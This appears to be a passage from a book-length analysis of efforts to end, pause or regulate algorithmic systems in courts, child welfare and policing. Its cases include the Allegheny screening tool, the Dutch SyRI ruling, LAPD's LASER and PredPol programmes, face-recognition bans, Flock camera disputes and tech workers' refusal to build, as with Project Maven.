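Courts can replace a risk score with something other than a judge's instinct. Illinois ended cash bail in 2023, and *Pretrial Detention and Supervision Under the PFA* reports that average jail populations fell by 14% in urban counties and 25% in rural ones in the first year. Most of the drop came early, and jail populations rose in some counties. The Illinois law didn't prohibit risk scores, so this is a test of ending cash bail, not of dropping software. In Massachusetts, a 2017 reform told judges to consider what a defendant could afford. *What's Happening in Pretrial Justice?* (Shang, 2025) reports that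 the share of white people in pretrial detention then fell by 40% and the share of Black people by 3.1%, so reforms that avoid algorithms can still widen a racial gap.

### Screening reports of child neglect

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used its Family Screening Tool since August 2016. When someone reports possible neglect, the software combines county records on the family into a score from 1 to 20. The score estimates the chance that a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024). At the highest scores the software recommends an investigation by default, but a supervisor can overrule it. The score isn't used for reports of abuse, because Pennsylvania law requires the county to investigate them.

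*Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026), the newest evaluation, is favourable. It compared reports from before and after the tool was introduced, using records from 2010 to 2020. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a report about a Black child than one about a white child. The tool narrowed that gap by 3.3 points. The gap in how often children were taken from home within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or 48%. To rule out a general trend, the researchers also compared neglect reports with the abuse reports that screeners never scored, and got similar results. Wrong decisions in both directions became less common for both Black and white children.

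Caution is warranted because Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped create the tool they were evaluating. All three researchers also judge a decision right or wrong by whether the child was later removed, which the agency and the courts decide. If those bodies remove Black children too readily, this standard contains the bias that the researchers want to measure.

A gap can also narrow in an undesirable way. An earlier evaluation found that the tool reduced racial disparity in the county's decisions to open cases, partly because the county opened more cases on white families. NCCPR (2019), an advocacy group that wants fewer investigations and removals, accepted the finding but said the tool had reduced the disparity "in the worst possible way". If officials investigate 50 of every 100 Black families reported and 40 of every 100 white ones, they can close the gap by investigating ten more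 white families or ten fewer Black families per 100. Both changes would produce the same result on a metric that records only the difference.

The tool's effect also depends on the people using it. On its own, the tool would have recommended investigating two-thirds of the Black children reported and about half of the others, according to research described by the Pulitzer Center. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022) reports that the county's screeners narrowed that difference. Rittenhouse and colleagues reply that the county never meant the software to decide alone. Both claims can be true, and they suggest that a county that cut its staff and relied on the score would lose much of the benefit.

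The strongest evidence for keeping such a tool comes from Grimon and Mills, who ran a trial in a Colorado county that randomly determined, for each of 4,681 reports, whether the team of social workers could consult a score like Allegheny's. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 6 percentage points, or 29%, among children whose teams had the score. The differences in harm between Black and white children, and between poorer and better-off children, fell by half. Workers with the score also investigated fewer low-risk Black families. The gain came less from following the score than from having more attention for details of the new report, which the software did not consider.

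The social workers had helped design the tool and used it voluntarily, so it was closer to Scandinavian participatory design than critics of risk scores might expect. The families had no comparable role in the trial. Black children made up only about 4% of the children involved with the agency, so the racial findings may not carry over to Pittsburgh, where Black children account for more than half of the reports. Hospital records also show injuries but not the distress of a wrongly investigated family. Still, the result is a serious problem for anyone who wants to abolish every tool of this kind, because more children might have been injured if this one had been ended.

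Oregon, by contrast, decided to drop its screening tool, which it had modelled partly on Allegheny's. Officials announced the decision in 2022, weeks after the Associated Press reported on racial disparities in Allegheny's tool, and said staff would work through a structured set of questions instead. No trial compared the two methods, so nobody can say whether the change left Oregon's children better off.

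### The Pretrial Justice Institute changes its mind

For years the Pretrial Justice Institute, an American organisation that campaigns for fewer people in jail awaiting trial, urged courts to replace cash bail with risk scores. On 7 February 2020 it withdrew its support, arguing in its *Updated Position on Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* (2020) that the tools rely on data that reflect structural racism, "regardless of their science, brand, or age". The institute had already opposed using the scores to decide on detention, and now also opposed using them to set curfews, drug tests or electronic monitoring.

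The institute also admitted that civil rights groups and people who had been through the courts had raised objections about three years earlier, and that it had been too busy fighting cash bail to listen. "We did not have the right people at the table," the staff wrote, particularly people the system had directly affected. The institute had wanted to help defendants but had chosen the remedy without them, a mistake design justice advocates would recognise.

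Weeks earlier, Ohio's Supreme Court had removed a requirement for risk scores from its reform proposals after lobbying by the state's ACLU. But the tools remained common. The Appeal's *Criminal Justice Group Drops Support For Pretrial Risk Assessment Tools* gave an estimate of 1,000 counties using them, and Imai and colleagues write that dozens of jurisdictions still give judges the Public Safety Assessment in 2026. The institute offered to help courts that had adopted scores on its advice, but had no power to make them stop using them.

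Desmarais and colleagues objected in an article that grew out of an open letter endorsed by 19 other scholars, calling abolition "a major step backward". They argued that without the score, judges would still weigh criminal records, but less consistently and out of sight. They pointed to studies in which judges who used scores detained fewer people. They agreed with the institute that courts should detain very few people before trial.

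The two sides also disputed accuracy. In a later statement the institute called the scores "very weak guesses", while Desmarais and colleagues said they were much better than chance. Both descriptions can be true of the same tool. Reviews of pretrial scores put their accuracy at 0.64 to 0.73, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. This is the probability that a tool ranks a randomly chosen person who goes on to offend above one who does not. Violent rearrests are rare, typically between 1% and 3% of people released. If 20 of 1,000 people released will be rearrested for violence, a tool with an accuracy of 0.7 that flagged 200 people might include 9 of those 20. Picking 200 people at random would include about 4, so the tool is more than twice as good as chance, but 191 of the people it flagged would not be rearrested for violence.

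Later evidence hasn't settled the argument. Policy Research, a consultancy that ran a three-year study with two universities, concluded that most pretrial scores work equally well across race and gender. John Monahan, one of the three researchers who had replied to the institute, led the study. It found one clear failure, a common tool that could not predict missed court dates among Native American defendants in rural South Dakota. The institute's racial argument doesn't depend on such failures, because the institute objects that even an accurate tool would reproduce decisions made by unequal police and courts.

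### The Dutch court and SyRI

SyRI (System Risk Indication) was a Dutch government system for finding people who might be cheating on benefits or taxes. Under a 2014 law, public bodies could combine up to 17 kinds of data, including records of work, debts, housing and education, to produce a list of addresses worth investigating. The government used it only in neighbourhoods it considered problem areas. It kept the risk model secret and did not tell people when the software had flagged them.

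Civil rights organisations, the country's largest trade union federation and two well-known writers sued. Residents of two districts in Rotterdam also protested, and the city's mayor ended a SyRI project there in 2019. On 5 February 2020, two days before the Pretrial Justice Institute's announcement, a court in The Hague ruled that the law violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The judges accepted that the state could use new technology against fraud, but objected that neither citizens nor the court could check how this system worked or whether it discriminated against poor people and migrants.

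The SyRI case shows how affected people can stop a system without winning a vote. Most Dutch people lived outside the targeted districts and might well have approved of SyRI. The plaintiffs didn't have to persuade them, or prove that any particular person had been wrongly flagged. Comparing SyRI with a replacement was also not difficult, because the newspaper *de Volkskrant* had reported in 2019 that SyRI had not uncovered any new cases of fraud.

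The government did not appeal, but the ruling was based on missing safeguards, so officials could try again with better ones. In December 2022 the newsroom Lighthouse Reports found that the government had kept using a slightly altered version of SyRI in some poor neighbourhoods. In 2024 the Senate approved a law that lets several partnerships of public bodies, some of which include private companies, pool data to fight fraud and organised crime. The law, which opponents had nicknamed "Super SyRI", began to take effect in March 2025.

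Amsterdam tried to build a fair program for choosing which welfare applications to investigate. It tested the program for bias and consulted a council that represents benefit recipients, whose members opposed it. Engineers corrected an early bias against migrants, but in a live trial the program wrongly flagged Dutch citizens and women more often, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding problems. After spending about half a million euros, the city abandoned the program, which the recipients had wanted to refuse from the start. Lighthouse Reports, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw* reported the case in 2025.

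### Moratoriums, burdens of proof and expiry dates

Governments can also impose a moratorium, suspending a system until someone has answered a question about it. The effects of a pause vary. In Dane County, suspending the assessment would have made no measurable difference to the accuracy of bail decisions, but in the Colorado county it might have meant more injured children, and officials would not have known this without the trial. A moratorium is therefore easiest to defend before a system goes into use, when nobody yet relies on it. It also needs a stated condition for ending, or the side that benefits from delay will have no reason to answer the question.

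Another approach is to require an organisation to prove that a system works before using it. Without such a rule, each side can treat missing evidence as a point in its favour. The policy director of the Ohio ACLU told The Appeal that no robust studies showed pretrial risk assessment tools outperforming judges, while Desmarais and colleagues replied to critics that the evidence of worsening disparities "simply is not there". The Appeal's *New Data Suggests Risk Assessment Tools Have Little Impact on Pretrial Incarceration* reports, from interviews with 38 pretrial agencies and emails from 18 others, that few places monitored whether their tools increased release or reduced missed court dates.

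Some governments and campaigners ask for less than proof that a tool helps. On its courts' *Pretrial Release* page, California publishes studies of how accurate its counties' risk tools are and recommendations for reducing bias. *Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a set of civil rights principles, would require independent testing, let defence lawyers challenge scores, and have predictions phrased as the chance of success instead of failure. These protections are useful, but a tool could meet all of them and still improve nothing, as the one in Dane County did. A better test is to compare decisions made with the tool to those made without it.

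That test requires many cases. If 30% of released defendants get into trouble and a tool might cut that to 28%, researchers would need roughly 8,000 cases with the tool and 8,000 without it to be reasonably sure of detecting the change. Most counties see too few cases. A state could run one trial across many counties, or require the seller to pay for it. Otherwise, small improvements would go unproved. Critics would also have to accept the results, but an abolitionist would still want a prison tool gone even if a trial showed that it worked.

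Under a sunset clause, the legal authority for a system expires on a set date unless legislators renew it. Kentucky shows why one evaluation at the start isn't enough. An evaluator in the first months would have credited risk scores with a 13-point rise in release, but an evaluator a few years later would have found less than half that. An expiry date also means that opponents don't need a majority to end the system, because it ends if legislators do nothing. But renewal can become routine. Congress put expiry dates on several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 and extended them repeatedly before three of them lapsed in March 2020.

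## Campaigns against police algorithms and cameras

Through the 2010s the Los Angeles Police Department (LAPD) ran two programmes that identified people for officers to watch and places to patrol. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, formed in 2011 in the downtown district of Skid Row, campaigned to end both rather than improve them or supervise them more closely. Both programmes ended, but the coalition says the department carried on under another name. The coalition also influenced the workbook from Our Data Bodies.

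### How LASER scored people and places

Operation LASER, short for Los Angeles Strategic Extraction and Restoration, began in September 2011 in Newton, a police area south of downtown, and had spread to 16 of the city's 21 areas by 2018. Federal grants paid for most of it. Its designers, who included the consultancy Justice & Security Strategies, compared it to a surgeon removing tumours with a laser, with people as the tumours.

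Analysts read each day's arrest reports and field interview cards, which officers fill in after stopping someone, and looked for guns and violence. They then assembled a file on anyone who stood out, using software from the data company Palantir, and added up points. The Appeal's *The LAPD Has a New Surveillance Formula, Powered by Palantir* published the October 2017 checklist, which the coalition had obtained by suing. An analyst gave a person:

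- 5 points for gang membership
- 5 points for being on parole or probation
- 5 points for each arrest for a violent crime in the past two years
- 5 points for each incident involving a gun in the past two years
- 1 point for each "quality" contact with police in the past two years

Each area listed its 12 highest-scoring people as "chronic offenders" and kept five to ten more in reserve. Officers received a bulletin with the person's photograph, address, cars and recent contacts. The bulletin carried an approved warning that the person was not wanted and that the bulletin alone did not justify a stop. Officers could check for warrants, knock on the person's door or send them a letter.

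Suppose a man is on probation and officers have labelled him a gang member. He has no recent arrest for violence and no gun incident, but police have recorded 12 contacts with him, so he scores 22. Another man has two recent arrests for violent crime, one gun incident and nothing else on his file, so he scores 15. The first man ranks higher on the list, mostly because officers labelled him a gang member and kept stopping him.

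The coalition called this a "racist feedback loop", in which stops added points to a person's score and higher scores led to more stops. The strength of the loop depends on what counted as a "quality" contact. LAPD staff said a contact counted only if a gun was involved, but no document defined the term. The Appeal found a file on a man whom officers had stopped twice a day on four days within six weeks, which it reckoned was worth eight points. Most people with detailed scores had fewer than five such contacts, so the gang label and arrests mattered more to their scores.

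LASER also targeted places. Architecture of Surveillance's *Operation LASER* describes how analysts mapped gun crime and other violence, coloured the densest clusters red and drew boxes around them. There were 40 of these zones by December 2018. Inside them, officers picked out "anchor points" such as liquor stores and car parks. Patrols were to spend their spare time in the zones, and the department counted those hours as "dosage".

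### How PredPol forecast locations

PredPol was a commercial product that grew out of research by university professors, and the LAPD first used it in 2011. The software analyzed ten years of records on the type, place and time of crimes and marked the 500-by-500-foot boxes where a crime was most likely in the next 12 hours. It did not score individuals. Los Angeles used it only for car theft and theft from cars.

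The underlying model, which George Mohler, Jeffrey Brantingham and colleagues published in 2015, borrows from the study of earthquakes. A burglary raises the chance of another one nearby for a while, as a tremor does. For each box, the expected rate of crime at time t is:

rate(t) = μ + the sum, over past crimes in the box, of θ × ω × e^(−ω × days since that crime)

Here μ is the box's usual rate, θ is the average number of further crimes that one crime sets off, and ω controls how fast the effect fades. In a box with a usual rate of 0.01 car crimes a day, a θ of 0.2 and an ω of 0.1, the expected rate triples to 0.03 a day just after a theft and falls to about 0.017 ten days later. The software ranked the boxes and sent officers to the top ones.

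Mohler and Brantingham, who helped found the company, also tested its software in a controlled trial in three Los Angeles areas. Crime was almost twice as likely in the boxes the software chose as in those the department's analysts chose. Patrols that followed the software cut expected crime by 7.4%, about twice the reduction from following the analysts. A second study from the same trial found no significant change in the share of minority people among those arrested.

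The software looks much worse in an independent test. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) compared the company's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, with reported crimes and found that fewer than 1% were correct. The two results are compatible. Los Angeles covers 472 square miles, or about 52,600 boxes. If 60 car crimes happened there in 12 hours, a box picked at random would contain one about 0.1% of the time. Software that was right 1% of the time would be about nine times better than chance, but 99 of every 100 boxes it flagged would still have no car crime.

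The feedback objection is also weaker here than for LASER. Owners report stolen cars, often because insurers require it, so extra patrols add fewer new records of car theft than of drug offences, which police mostly discover themselves. The coalition answers that location is a proxy for race and class in a city as segregated as Los Angeles, whichever crimes the software counts.

### What the records showed

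The coalition asked for LASER's records in 2017 and 2018 and sued when the department largely ignored the requests. In May 2018 it published the documents with a report, *Before the Bullet Hits the Body*, based partly on focus groups with residents. The report calls for the abolition of policing rather than "transparency" or "oversight" of an institution it describes as violent by design.

That July the city's police commission, the civilian body that oversees the LAPD, held a special meeting, and in August it ordered its inspector general to investigate. The department stopped adding names to the chronic offender database the same month but did not tell the public until the following March, when the inspector general published the results in *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019).

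The database held 637 people, of whom the department had marked 234 as active. One name appeared twice.

| | Active "chronic offenders" | People arrested for serious violent crime, 2012–2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Latino | 53% | 49% |
| Black | 31% | 34% |
| White | 15% | 12% |

Black people make up less than a tenth of the city's population. Their share of the list was more than three times their share of the population, but about the same as their share of arrests. Which comparison matters depends on how well arrests reflect conduct, the same question that divided people over COMPAS.

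The coalition's own figures are higher. In *Police Technology and the Danger of Reform*, Rahman (2022), one of the coalition's lawyers and organisers, says nearly half the people on the lists were Black, a figure from a later coalition report that may cover other names. Citing the inspector general, he also says a fifth of those targeted had no past arrests. On the page he cites, the inspector general instead reports that 112 of the 637 people (18%) had a score of zero, apparently because some areas never calculated scores, so some of them may have had long records.

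Of the eight areas that the inspector general's staff visited, two did not use the points at all, five took names on informal recommendation, and three included people arrested only for property crimes. Among people with detailed scores, 44% had at most one arrest for violence in the period counted. Nearly 30% of the people in the database had no follow-up recorded, and when officers tried to find someone for a probation check, they failed about 70% of the time.

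The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's most serious charge, made in *Co-optation and Counterinsurgency in Surveillance Reform*, is that in six months of 2016 the LAPD killed six men and boys in or near LASER zones, all Black or Latino and four of them teenagers. The inspector general checked the 637 people listed under LASER and found no shootings or other uses of force in the most serious category connected to the program, but that check would have missed anyone who was merely in a zone. The location of the six deaths does not prove that LASER caused them, because analysts drew the zones where gun violence was already highest and police were already most active. Nobody has published a comparison with similar streets outside the zones.

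The evidence that LASER reduced crime was just as weak. Its designers reported that homicides in Newton fell from 36 in 2011 to 16 in 2012, but this was a one-year change in one area, and homicide numbers that small vary a great deal by chance. Across all the city's zones, violent crime fell 5% from 2017 to 2018, compared with 4% outside them. The recorded patrol hours were also unreliable, since half of the 138,498 hours in 2018 came from empty police cars, many of them parked at three police buildings inside zones. In January 2019, 74% of the 24,247 recorded visits to PredPol's boxes lasted less than a minute.

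### The end of both programmes

On 9 April 2019 the commissioners questioned Chief Michel Moore, who credited the programmes with the lowest crime rates in years and stressed that the algorithms did not use race. The department dropped LASER the next day. In the Los Angeles Times article *LAPD ends another data-driven crime program touted to target violent offenders* (2019), the department's spokesman called the data "inconsistent". One commissioner said the programmes had eroded public trust and thanked residents for raising concerns.

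The department kept using PredPol for another year. In October 2019 the coalition gathered signatures from 450 academics on a letter against it, and on 15 April 2020 Moore ended its use. BuzzFeed News reported that he blamed the city's pandemic finances, while Hamid Khan of the coalition credited organising. Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the inspector general had written in 2019 that the company was then supplying the software free, though the department may have expected to start paying. After losing its best-known customer, the company renamed itself Geolitica in 2021 and closed at the end of 2023, when another police technology firm took on its engineers.

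The campaign won with help from institutions that the coalition rejects. The documents were released under a public records law, and an official auditor showed that the department could not defend its own data. The coalition would answer that neither would have happened without weekly protests at the commission, and the order of events supports that. The Stop LAPD Spying Coalition's *Data-Driven Policing* says that members attend commission meetings to watch and confront the police, and that they don't regard the commission as a legitimate overseer.

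### A new name for the same policing?

In the month that it dropped PredPol, the LAPD published a guidebook to a new approach. In a July 2020 letter to the commission, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition (2020) argued that the new approach reorganised the old programmes. The guidebook, which ten LAPD staff wrote, is the best evidence for judging this claim. *Data-Informed, Community-Focused Policing in the Los Angeles Police Department* (Hackman, Medina and colleagues, 2021) describes methods that match the old ones fairly closely.

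| Before April 2020 | In the guidebook |
|---|---|
| LASER zones around clusters of gun crime and other violence | "Neighborhood Engagement Areas" where crime has risen in the past year |
| Anchor points such as liquor stores | "Micro-geographic locations" such as liquor stores, bars and bus stops |
| Chronic offenders, ranked by points | People on parole, probation or similar supervision, chosen by offence or by the county's risk rating |
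| PredPol's boxes for car crime | "Algorithm-generated density maps for property crimes" |
| Palantir | Palantir |

The coalition is largely right about places but only partly right about people, because the guidebook has no points, gang labels or quota of 12 names. A man who was on the old list because of a gang label and a dozen stops would not be on the new one unless he was on parole or probation. People on parole or probation would still get visits, and police in an area with many car thefts are told to check on residents previously convicted of stealing cars.

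Hackman and colleagues argue that policing by suppression alone leaves neighbourhoods feeling "over-policed, singled out, and unnerved". Commanders now have to answer for public trust as well as crime figures. The suggested remedies include street lighting, a bike lane and a different exit from a skate park. The coalition sees trees cut down and cameras put up in the name of safety. In its letter, it also rightly criticises the department because the guidebook supports close supervision of past offenders with a federal report that only measures how often released prisoners are arrested again. But the coalition goes too far in saying that the "recent" research on small locations dates from 2011 or earlier, because the guidebook also cites a 2018 review.

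Hackman and colleagues leave evaluation to the department. Outsiders have examined one part, a scheme begun in 2011 that assigns officers to housing projects for years at a time to run youth programmes and walk children to school. In 2020, a team at the University of California, Los Angeles, led by Jorja Leap, estimated that the scheme had prevented some violent crime at two of the original sites. The result is encouraging for patient, local policing, but the scheme doesn't depend on forecasting, so we can learn little from it about the maps or the offender checks.

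Rahman asks reformers what police would use instead if they stopped using data. He thinks only officers' prejudices would remain, and so concludes that policing should be abolished. Readers who reject that conclusion could answer that police should patrol where residents call for them, though calls have biases too, or that they should patrol less. The coalition's demand for abolition is consistent, but it means that no lesser change could count as success, which makes its claim that reform always fails hard to test.

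### City bans on face recognition

Other campaigners focused more narrowly on face recognition. In May 2019 San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 1 to stop city agencies, including the police, from using it, the first such ban in a US city. Somerville, Oakland, Berkeley and Cambridge followed within a year, and Boston, Minneapolis and the Portlands in Oregon and Maine did so later. Santa Cruz, which had tried predictive policing in 2011 and halted it in 2017, banned both predictive policing and face recognition in June 2020. Reuters counted about two dozen state and local governments that restricted police face recognition between 2019 and 2021.

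Some places later loosened their limits on police use of facial recognition or let them expire. In 2021 Virginia barred local police from using the software without the legislature's permission, but a year later it replaced that rule with one that allows the software subject to accuracy standards. California's ban on using it with police body cameras expired at the start of 2023. New Orleans banned the technology in December 2020 and let police use it again for violent crimes in July 2022, after murders had risen. San Francisco's ban remains in place, but in March 2024 voters there approved a measure that lets police try out new surveillance technology for a year before the Board of Supervisors approves a policy for it.

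After New Orleans police resumed facial recognition searches, they ran only 15 in about ten months, according to Politico, all but one of them for Black suspects. Nine searches produced no match, and three of the six matches were wrong. In 2025 *The Washington Post* reported that a private network of more than 200 cameras had also been scanning faces in the street and sending alerts to officers' phones, though the city's rules did not allow such general surveillance. The police paused the alerts.

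Police also got around bans by asking neighbouring agencies to run searches for them. *The Washington Post* found in 2024 that officers in San Francisco had asked other agencies to run at least five searches since the ban, and that officers in Austin had received at least 13 results from a nearby department. The San Francisco police said their requests had produced no matches. These 18 known searches over several years are far fewer than police in two large cities could have run with their own software, so the bans probably reduced use a good deal. But a ban on owning the software leaves an obvious gap if police can still act on another agency's search.

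### The Detroit arrests

Detroit kept using face recognition and became the city best known for the technology's errors. In January 2020 police wrongly arrested Robert Williams on his front lawn, in front of his wife and young daughters, for stealing watches worth $3,800 from a shop. The software had matched a blurred image from the shop's camera to his old driving licence photograph. A security contractor who had not seen the theft then picked him out of a set of photographs. He spent 30 hours in custody. Boston's council voted unanimously for its ban on the day in June that *The New York Times* reported his case.

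Williams was not the only person Detroit police wrongly arrested. They had arrested Michael Oliver in 2019 over a snatched phone, although he had tattoos on his arms and the man in the video did not. In February 2023 they arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking by a woman who showed no sign of pregnancy. All three are Black. In Williams's and Woodruff's cases, a witness chose a face the software had returned, and officers treated the choice as confirmation. But the software had searched for people who resembled the culprit, and a witness is likely to pick someone who does.

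Tawana Petty, one of the organisers behind Our Data Bodies, campaigned in Detroit for an end to face recognition, but the city chose to regulate it instead. In 2019 its police commissioners limited searches to still images and to investigations of violent crimes and home invasions, and in 2020 the council renewed the software contract. Williams sued, and in June 2024 the city settled for $300,000 and accepted restrictions that a federal court can enforce for four years. These bar police from arresting anyone solely on a face recognition result, or on a photo line-up that follows from such a result without independent evidence. They also require police to review cases back to 2017 in which they used the software to obtain a warrant.

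These rules protect strongly against the harm Williams suffered because they break the link between the match and the witness. They do not address objections to police searching millions of licence photographs, and they came after three people had already been arrested.

### The fight over Flock

In 2026 the most active disputes are about cameras that track cars. Flock Safety, an Atlanta company, sells roadside cameras that photograph every passing vehicle. Its software records the number plate, make and colour, and police can search these records, usually for the past 30 days. A department can also share its camera data with officers elsewhere, so a city that buys a few dozen cameras can join a national network.

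The sharing of camera data turned many councils against Flock. In 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local officers had run searches for immigration agents, and that a Texas officer had searched more than 83,000 cameras for a woman who had had an abortion. The local sheriff said his office was worried about her safety. Austin let its contract lapse that summer. Evanston, Illinois, told Flock to take its cameras down, and when the company put some back up, the city covered them.

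San Diego's council voted unanimously on 16 November 2026 to end the use of Flock's cameras, five months after a majority voted to keep them. In early December, the council in Providence, Rhode Island, went further and passed a ban. The mayor has promised to veto it, and the council would need a two-thirds majority to override the veto. Fresno, California, has also dropped Flock but replaced its cameras with a rival company's.

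Whether Fresno's change matters depends on what people objected to. A supplier without a national network might stop officers in Texas from searching a Californian city's records, provided the city also controls who gets access. Changing suppliers does not help if people objected to police keeping a record of where innocent people drive. Councils that vote only on a contract tend not to settle whether police should keep such records.

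New Hampshire law requires police to delete a license plate reading within three minutes, whichever company supplied the reader, unless the plate is on a list of wanted vehicles. Officers can still catch a stolen car as it passes, but they can't look up where somebody drove last week.

### What police lose

Officers most want to keep that ability to search past records. After a gunman killed two students at Brown University in December 2025, a member of the public described a car he had seen the suspect use, and police traced it through Providence's Flock cameras. Without stored records, police would have found it much harder to get a plate number from his description. Voting for a ban in Providence means accepting that a similar investigation could fail as a result.

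One case doesn't show how often the cameras help. Flock said in 2024 that its technology helped solve 10% of reported crime in the United States, but its own employees did the study, with two academics overseeing it. Independent research has been less favourable. A randomised experiment by Cynthia Lum and colleagues, published in 2011, found no reduction in crime when patrol cars with plate readers worked in high-crime places in two Virginia jurisdictions. Later research on fixed cameras found inconclusive evidence that police solved somewhat more car thefts and robberies. The cameras may well help solve individual cases without making a city safer.

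Research on police use of face recognition is inconsistent, even within one group. Thaddeus Johnson and colleagues reported in 2022 that police departments using it had wider racial gaps in arrests. In 2024 they compared 268 cities over more than two decades and linked the technology to less homicide and serious violence, without wider racial gaps in arrests for violent crime. Cities that adopt new software often make other changes too, such as hiring detectives, so neither study shows what a ban would do. A ban on predictive policing would seem to give up little crime prevention. Los Angeles could not show that LASER worked, and PredPol's inventors measured a reduction of a few per cent in car crime and burglary in their own trial.

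### Abolition or council control

The main alternative to abolition is a community-control law. Before police can buy or use a surveillance technology, they must publish what it does and the rules for using it, and the elected council must hold a hearing and vote. Police must then report every year. The American Civil Liberties Union began promoting a model version in 2016, and more than 20 cities and counties have passed similar laws. San Francisco's face recognition ban was part of one.

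New York's POST Act of 2020 is weaker, since it makes police disclose their tools and write policies for them but gives the council no vote. The coalition calls all such laws "surveillance bureaucracy". It obtained emails in which Brian Hofer, who helps cities write them, told the LAPD that "no surveillance proposal has been permanently rejected" under his model. The coalition takes this as proof that the laws exist to approve surveillance. It also obtained an email from Andrew Ferguson, a law professor, suggesting that the department use its predictive tools for "police accountability". The coalition's account includes no reply from either man. Ferguson told CBS News, for *LAPD not giving up on data-driven policing, even after scrapping controversial program*, that the lesson of the LASER audit was to involve the people affected before choosing the next technology.

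San Diego has been a better test of the coalition's argument than Los Angeles. Residents discovered that the city had installed thousands of streetlights with cameras to count traffic, and that police were using the cameras in investigations. The outcry led to a community-control law in 2022 and a privacy board of residents and experts. In 2023 the board advised against a police plan for new streetlight cameras with plate readers, and the council approved it anyway. Up to then, events had matched the coalition's prediction. But the law also required police to report on the cameras each year, which gave opponents repeated chances to bring their case back to the council, though no guarantee of winning. In November 2026 they won every vote.

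Such laws also have gaps that executives can use. In May 2025 Denver's council unanimously rejected a longer Flock contract, and the mayor then signed an extension for $498,500, just below the $500,000 threshold for council approval. The laws' definitions can also be too narrow. Meg Young, Michael Katell and P. M. Krafft found in 2019 that Seattle's law, which covered tools for watching people, could miss algorithms that sort the data afterwards. LASER's points were calculated from records the police already had, so a law limited to cameras and sensors might not have covered them.

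An outright ban is easier for residents to check, because an officer either ran a face search or did not. It also spares them from fighting each purchase, which matters when volunteers face salaried staff. But a ban applies to a named technology, and police can often get a similar result from a neighbour, a private camera network or another supplier. Abolition in the coalition's sense would close those routes, but no American city has come close to adopting it. The fourth premise of the case for refusal, that whatever replaces a system will be no worse, is also hardest to establish when that system is the police force. A council that wants the effect of a ban without abolition can prohibit practices, whoever supplies the software. It could forbid storing records of innocent drivers, making arrests that start from a face match, and listing people to visit because of past stops.

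## Engineers and researchers who decline to build

The campaigners in Los Angeles and San Diego had to persuade officials to give up systems that companies had already built. People who write software can object sooner by declining to build it. Their employers need their skills, so a company may hesitate to lose many of them at once.

Few of the people a system affects are in that position. In the benefits agency example, a claimant who withholds her bank records may lose her income, and the program continues without her. An engineer who refuses to write the program might lose a job but can probably find another, and if enough colleagues join him, there may be no program. But his employer can also hire someone else to write it, and the claimant will never know that he refused.

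Engineers also have less standing to decide than the claimant, who objects to what the agency does to her. They usually object on behalf of people they have never met, and they may be wrong about what those people want. In Barabas's terms, engineers who decline to build are resisting, but they re-centre the margins only if they then put their skills at those people's disposal.

### A pledge and a hashtag

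On 13 December 2016, the day before the heads of America's largest technology companies met President-elect Donald Trump, a group of tech workers published the Never Again pledge. Signatories refused to build a database of people by religion or to help with mass deportations. About 60 people signed on the first day, and nearly 3,000 had signed by the time the organisers closed the list, according to the ACLU.

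The lead organiser, Leigh Honeywell, was a security manager at the messaging company Slack. Digital.NYC reports that she insisted on a pledge because she saw a petition as a form of begging. Signatories stated what they themselves would do, without asking anyone's permission. Signing required little of them until an employer asked for work they had pledged to refuse, and the government never set up a religious registry. The promise about deportations was harder to keep, because immigration agencies were already customers of several technology companies.

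By 2018 workers at many companies were campaigning under the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt, which Costanza-Chock discusses in the last chapter of *Design Justice*. Microsoft employees pressed the company to drop a $19.4 million contract with Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that carries out deportations. Amazon employees objected to the company selling face recognition to police, and more than 2,000 people at IBM asked for the right to opt out of government work that violated civil liberties. Some engineers wrote back to recruiters explaining why they wouldn't work for the company, then posted their replies online.

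The consultancy McKinsey ended a $20 million contract with ICE, while Booz Allen Hamilton, Deloitte and PricewaterhouseCoopers kept advising the agency. Costanza-Chock thinks the campaigns drew attention because they were tied to larger movements, such as the protests against separating migrant children from their parents. Costanza-Chock wants tech workers to build alternatives as well as refuse.

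### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to find people, vehicles and other objects in drone footage with AI, because the military had more video than its analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the software. Liz Fong-Jones, a Google engineer whom NeverAgain.tech's *About the pledge organizers* lists among the people behind the 2016 pledge, drew attention to the project in an internal blog post. Many of her colleagues feared that the military would use their work to choose whom to kill, according to AI Now Institute's *The Great Google Revolt*.

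Nearly 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract and promise never to build "warfare technology". About a dozen resigned. Gizmodo's *Google Employees Resign in Protest Against Pentagon Contract* (2018) describes these as the first known mass resignations at the company over a business decision. In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms.

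The Pentagon continued Maven without Google. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026) reports that Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until early 2020, when Apple bought the company and stopped the work. Microsoft and Amazon were willing to take Google's place. Palantir, whose software the LAPD had used for LASER, built the platform on which officers view Maven's results and choose targets. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, the ceiling on Palantir's Maven contract passed $1 billion in 2025, and American forces used the platform to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

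Those figures don't show that the protest was futile, because Google's main contribution was software that recognises objects, and Palantir might have grown just as large if Google had stayed. The protesters changed what Google itself would do for several years. In October 2018 it dropped out of the bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, while Microsoft and Amazon stayed in. Google left partly because it couldn't be sure that the work would fit its new principles.

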